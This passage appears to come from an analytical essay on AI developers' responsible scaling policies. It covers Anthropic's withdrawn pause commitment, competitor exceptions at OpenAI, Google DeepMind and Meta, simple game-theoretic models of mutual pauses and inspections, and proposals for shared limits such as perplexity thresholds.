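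A developer that stops for long enough would also lose revenue, staff and access to the most advanced models, which its safety researchers need to study. During a short pause, it would still have its existing models. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still encourage better practices to some extent when it isn't in the lead. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the November announcement, although one morning's trading is little evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause.

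*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, gave illustrative odds for the argument that stopping alone is a bad bet. In this example, Anthropic believes things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it moves quickly, but only 60 percent when someone else does.

That comparison leaves out the possibility that the others also slow down. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would then be 95 percent, and *r* is the probability that a lone pause persuades them. Stopping is the better choice if:

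0.95*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*) > 0.80

This is true when *r* is above about 57 percent. Few people would be that confident about a rival's response today, so on these odds Anthropic's conclusion holds. That conclusion would be much weaker if companies could show each other that they had stopped.

Even if all four premises are correct, they support an exception for close races against careless rivals, which version 2.2 already had. That version required Anthropic to show that a competitor was behaving dangerously before relaxing its own requirements. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to delay only if the evidence about its competitors meets the conditions in the appendix. This changes the default from stopping to continuing when nobody knows what competitors are doing.

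### Objections and replies

Some people relied on the promise to pause. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and the pause was among the company's best-known commitments. Governments also drew on the principles behind the early frameworks when they wrote their laws. Anthropic always called the policy a living document and reserved the right to revise it. But a commitment is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to reach that point.

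The new conditions are also difficult to enforce because Anthropic judges whether they apply. It decides what counts as "clear evidence", a "significant lead" and a model that competitors will develop "soon", and it admits that it will often lack the information to make these judgements. Its rivals have unreleased models, so it may never have clear evidence that none of them is close. An honest company could therefore follow the appendix and never have to delay. The old policy also left the crucial judgements to Anthropic, but they were mostly about its own models, which it can test.

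Finally, if each company will stop only when its rivals do, all of them may continue even though they would all prefer to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raised the related worry that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta dropped its stop rule six weeks later, though outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's decision influenced Meta's.

GovAI still concluded that, on balance, a company should be honest about its constraints rather than maintain commitments it won't honor. A false promise may be worse than none, because governments and competitors may plan around a pause that never happens.

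Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, pushed for the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post on LessWrong. He argued that a requirement drives useful work when it is difficult but achievable, as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse were. In his view, requirements that a company can't realistically meet give its staff the wrong incentives. They may look for a lenient interpretation, or for evidence that a model is below the threshold, rather than for whatever would reduce the risk most. He also accepted that Anthropic was partly responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably committed to pause.

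Karnofsky's argument is persuasive against detailed lists of safeguards written years in advance, but less so against the promise to pause. Anthropic could have replaced its lists with a general duty to make a strong argument for safety, as it did in its recommendations, and still promised to pause whenever it couldn't make one. The case for dropping that promise depends on competition, not on the problems with the lists.

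### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI wrote its own exception into the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It applies if another leading developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
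- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition limits a race to the bottom between companies with the same clause. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and OpenAI required 80, it could drop to 41 after a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards of 40. The rival couldn't then use an identical clause to go lower, because it would have to stay above 41. But a rival without such a clause could drop to 20, and OpenAI could then drop to 21. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, although OpenAI would be assessing its own effect on a world that the rival had already made more dangerous.

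OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's new policy. It applies only after OpenAI has confirmed that a competitor has built the dangerous system. In Anthropic's appendix, uncertainty about competitors removes the duty to delay.

Google DeepMind has a looser arrangement than OpenAI and doesn't promise to stay more careful than the least careful company. It wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 still lets it take other companies' security and models into account.

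Meta's framework has no explicit exception for competitors, but on one reading of "uniquely enable", a competitor's release could move a Meta model out of the Critical tier. Meta wouldn't have to announce that it was relaxing a rule, because the model would then fall under a lower tier's rules.

### A conditional promise between two developers

A promise to stop if others stop can work only under certain conditions. Suppose Heron's developer has one rival with an equally dangerous model. Each company can stop until its safeguards are ready, or continue. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, based on both profit and the risk of catastrophe. The first score in each pair is for Heron's developer.

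| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer stops | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| Heron's developer continues | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

Heron's developer gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing if the rival stops, but 0 by stopping and 3 by continuing if the rival continues. The rival faces the same choice. A conditional promise is therefore stable here, because neither company gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

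Mutual racing is stable too, so each company has to be confident about the other. If *q* is the probability that the rival will stop, stopping is better when:

8*q* > 7*q* + 3(1 − *q*)

This requires *q* to be above 75 percent. A company that is only 70 percent sure its rival will stop will therefore continue, even though both would prefer to stop. More competitors make the problem worse. If four competitors each independently have a 90 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only about 66 percent.

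Now suppose that continuing alone is worth 10, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market. Each company then does better by continuing whatever the other does, and neither can believe the other's promise. Inspections could change this. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch a company secretly continuing before it gains an advantage, after which the other company resumes and both score 3. Cheating doesn't pay if:

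3*p* + 10(1 − *p*) < 8

The inspectors would therefore have to catch more than about 29 percent of violations, and catch them early. If the cheater already has a decisive lead, its rival's threat to resume does little to deter it.

Inspectors would need to know which large training jobs are running, what the company had planned before the pause, and whether it has moved its computing power to another kind of training. In the case of Anthropic's delay, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't tell from a press announcement, but an evaluator inside the company with access to its schedules and computing records probably could.

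### Proposals for shared limits

By late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly asking for common rules. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Under Amodei's plan, companies would give evaluators access similar to that of employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also planned to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

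OpenAI made its main proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on those limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step up. This resembles the tiers in a safety framework, except that competitors would share the thresholds.

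Shared thresholds need a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers give the model a passage and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then calculate:

loss = the average of −ln(*p*)

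perplexity = e^loss

Under Pachocki's plan, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. At 80 percent, its perplexity would be 1.25.

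Unlike a limit on computing power, perplexity also reflects improvements in training efficiency. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered it much better than computing power alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure. But perplexity is more general than the frameworks' capability tiers. It can't show whether a model can break into a bank, so developers would still need tests for particular dangers.

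Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not reflect what they learn later through reinforcement learning. Companies could easily game it. A limit on loss would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI repeatedly paused in 2026.

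A limit on perplexity could slow development considerably, but it wouldn't hold a model's abilities at a fixed level. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity before later training, scores on a broad index of ability rose 52 percent as fast as scores for the best open models overall. If leading companies' models followed the same pattern, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 under a limit (95 percent confidence interval, roughly 16 to 34 months). Ivanov doubts that the result transfers reliably to those companies, especially if a limit led them to concentrate on later training.

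The measure is also hard to verify. Loss depends on the text used for the test, so companies' figures are comparable only if they all use the same text. But if developers know the text, they can train on it. Independent evaluators could keep the text secret and run the test themselves, but companies would have to give them access to models before release.

Amodei's November essay proposed a law that would include a different kind of limit. Nolan reports that a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, which would allow 26. The trial may reveal practical problems, but a two-week wait would barely slow a company whose models take months to train.

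Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's wider strategy encourages its competitors to race towards both superintelligence and better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. Amodei maintains that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

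Unlike a voluntary promise, a law could penalize a developer for continuing alone. In the version of the two-developer example where continuing alone is worth 10 points, a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 points would make stopping the better response to a rival that stops. The fines in California and New York are probably far too small to have that effect. An American law also wouldn't bind developers in China, which is why Amodei's plan includes an international agreement.
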